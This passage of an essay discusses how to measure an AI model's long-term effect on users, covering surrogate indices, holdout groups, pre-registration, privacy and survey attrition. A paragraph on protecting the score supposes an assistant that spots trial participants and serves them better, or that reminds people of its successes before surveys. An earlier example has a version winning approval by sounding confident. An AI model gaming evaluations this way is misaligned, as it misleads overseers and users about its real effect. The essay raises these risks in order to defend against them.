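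According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), the method relies on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that knowing which version a person used would not improve the prediction once the short-term measurements are known. The second, comparability, is that early and late answers are related in the same way in the new trial as in the old data.

The invented example shows what happens when surrogacy fails. Suppose that among earlier users, 70% of those who gave a thumbs-up endorsed the assistant three months later, against 40% of the rest. The predicted endorsement would be

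- for version A, 0.82 × 70% + 0.18 × 40% = 64.6%
- for version B, 0.74 × 70% + 0.26 × 40% = 62.2%

The index predicts that A will win by 2.4 points, but A loses by 8 points. Thumbs-ups predicted endorsement among earlier users, but A got its extra thumbs-ups by sounding confident, and that confidence later let people down. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that raises short-term engagement and lowers long-term retention. It also raises the problem of hidden common causes. For instance, cheerful people may give more thumbs-ups now and more endorsement later, which would make a thumbs-up look more informative than it is.

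Better early measurements would help, such as whether people had acted on the advice after a week and whether they regretted it. A simpler option is what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate, which uses the early effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the later effect on the same measure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the factor over a month was about 0.36 for the warmer versions' lead in engagingness. Applying that factor to version A's endorsement would wrongly predict a smaller lead, because its lead after a day became a deficit.

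Surrogates have worked well for some business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), predictions from more than a month of data were indistinguishable from the true effect on revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes from experiments at Netflix that the benefit of running more short tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of long ones. But companies already have years of revenue records, while few developers have comparable records of endorsement. Developers would need at least one full trial to fit the prediction and further trials to check that it still held.

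### Keeping some users on an older version

Many platforms already exempt some users from design changes and compare them with everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) urges platforms to run these holdout experiments continuously, for at least 12 months, with public results and independent audits. The institute expects publication to change incentives, because a company would have to disclose when its updates left people less satisfied than the holdout group. It proposes that the auditors who check large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act also examine these experiments.

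Even a small holdout can provide a large sample. If an assistant has 100 million users, a 1% holdout contains a million people. If only 2% of them answer a survey, the developer gets 20,000 responses. That is nearly enough to detect an effect of 0.027 SD, although such a low response rate could bias the result.

For assistants, a holdout would require the developer to keep the older version running for a year after replacing it. That version would need security fixes, and its users would soon hear that their friends had something better. A holdout also measures the combined effect of a year's changes, so it cannot show which of them helped. It compares the new version only with the old one, so if both encouraged people to hand over their decisions, the score could be zero even though users would have been better off with neither.

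### Protecting the score

Once a score affects sales or bonuses, developers will have reasons to raise it without improving the assistant. A company could pick the question or time horizon that gives the highest score after seeing the results, so it should publish its plan beforehand and let an outside organization run the survey. The assistant should not be able to tell who is in the trial, or it could serve participants more carefully than other users. The assistant might also learn to remind people of its successes just before a survey. Sending surveys on random dates would make this harder.

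An assistant can still adapt somewhat to the answers even if they are kept out of training. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the one with the highest score, it has selected for whatever produces high scores, including luck. With 1,570 people per version, the best of 20 identical versions would score about 0.05 SD above average by chance. The winning version therefore needs a second trial with new participants.

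Privacy need not be a large obstacle, because the score requires only each person's assigned version and survey answers. The outside organization can store the answers under a random code, and nobody has to read the conversations. The aims people write down can still be sensitive. For example, someone might write that they want to leave their husband. Participants should be able to skip questions and have their data deleted, as they could in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

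Losing participants threatens the result more directly, so the organization should keep surveying people who stop using the assistant. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 no longer used chatbots, and a survey shown only inside an app would have missed them. Researchers can also calculate how different the people who never reply would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose only 70% of each group in the invented trial answered at three months. B's lead would disappear only if endorsement among A's missing users were about 19 points higher than among B's, and whether that is plausible depends on why people left.

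A developer may also replace both versions before the six-month survey. The result would describe products that are no longer available, and a surrogate index fitted to them might not apply to their successors. Testing a design choice, such as whether an assistant asks questions before giving advice, would produce a finding that stays useful longer than testing a particular model. The developer could repeat the test on each new model to see whether the result holds. It could also enroll a new group every month. The first score would still take six months, but a new one would follow every month.
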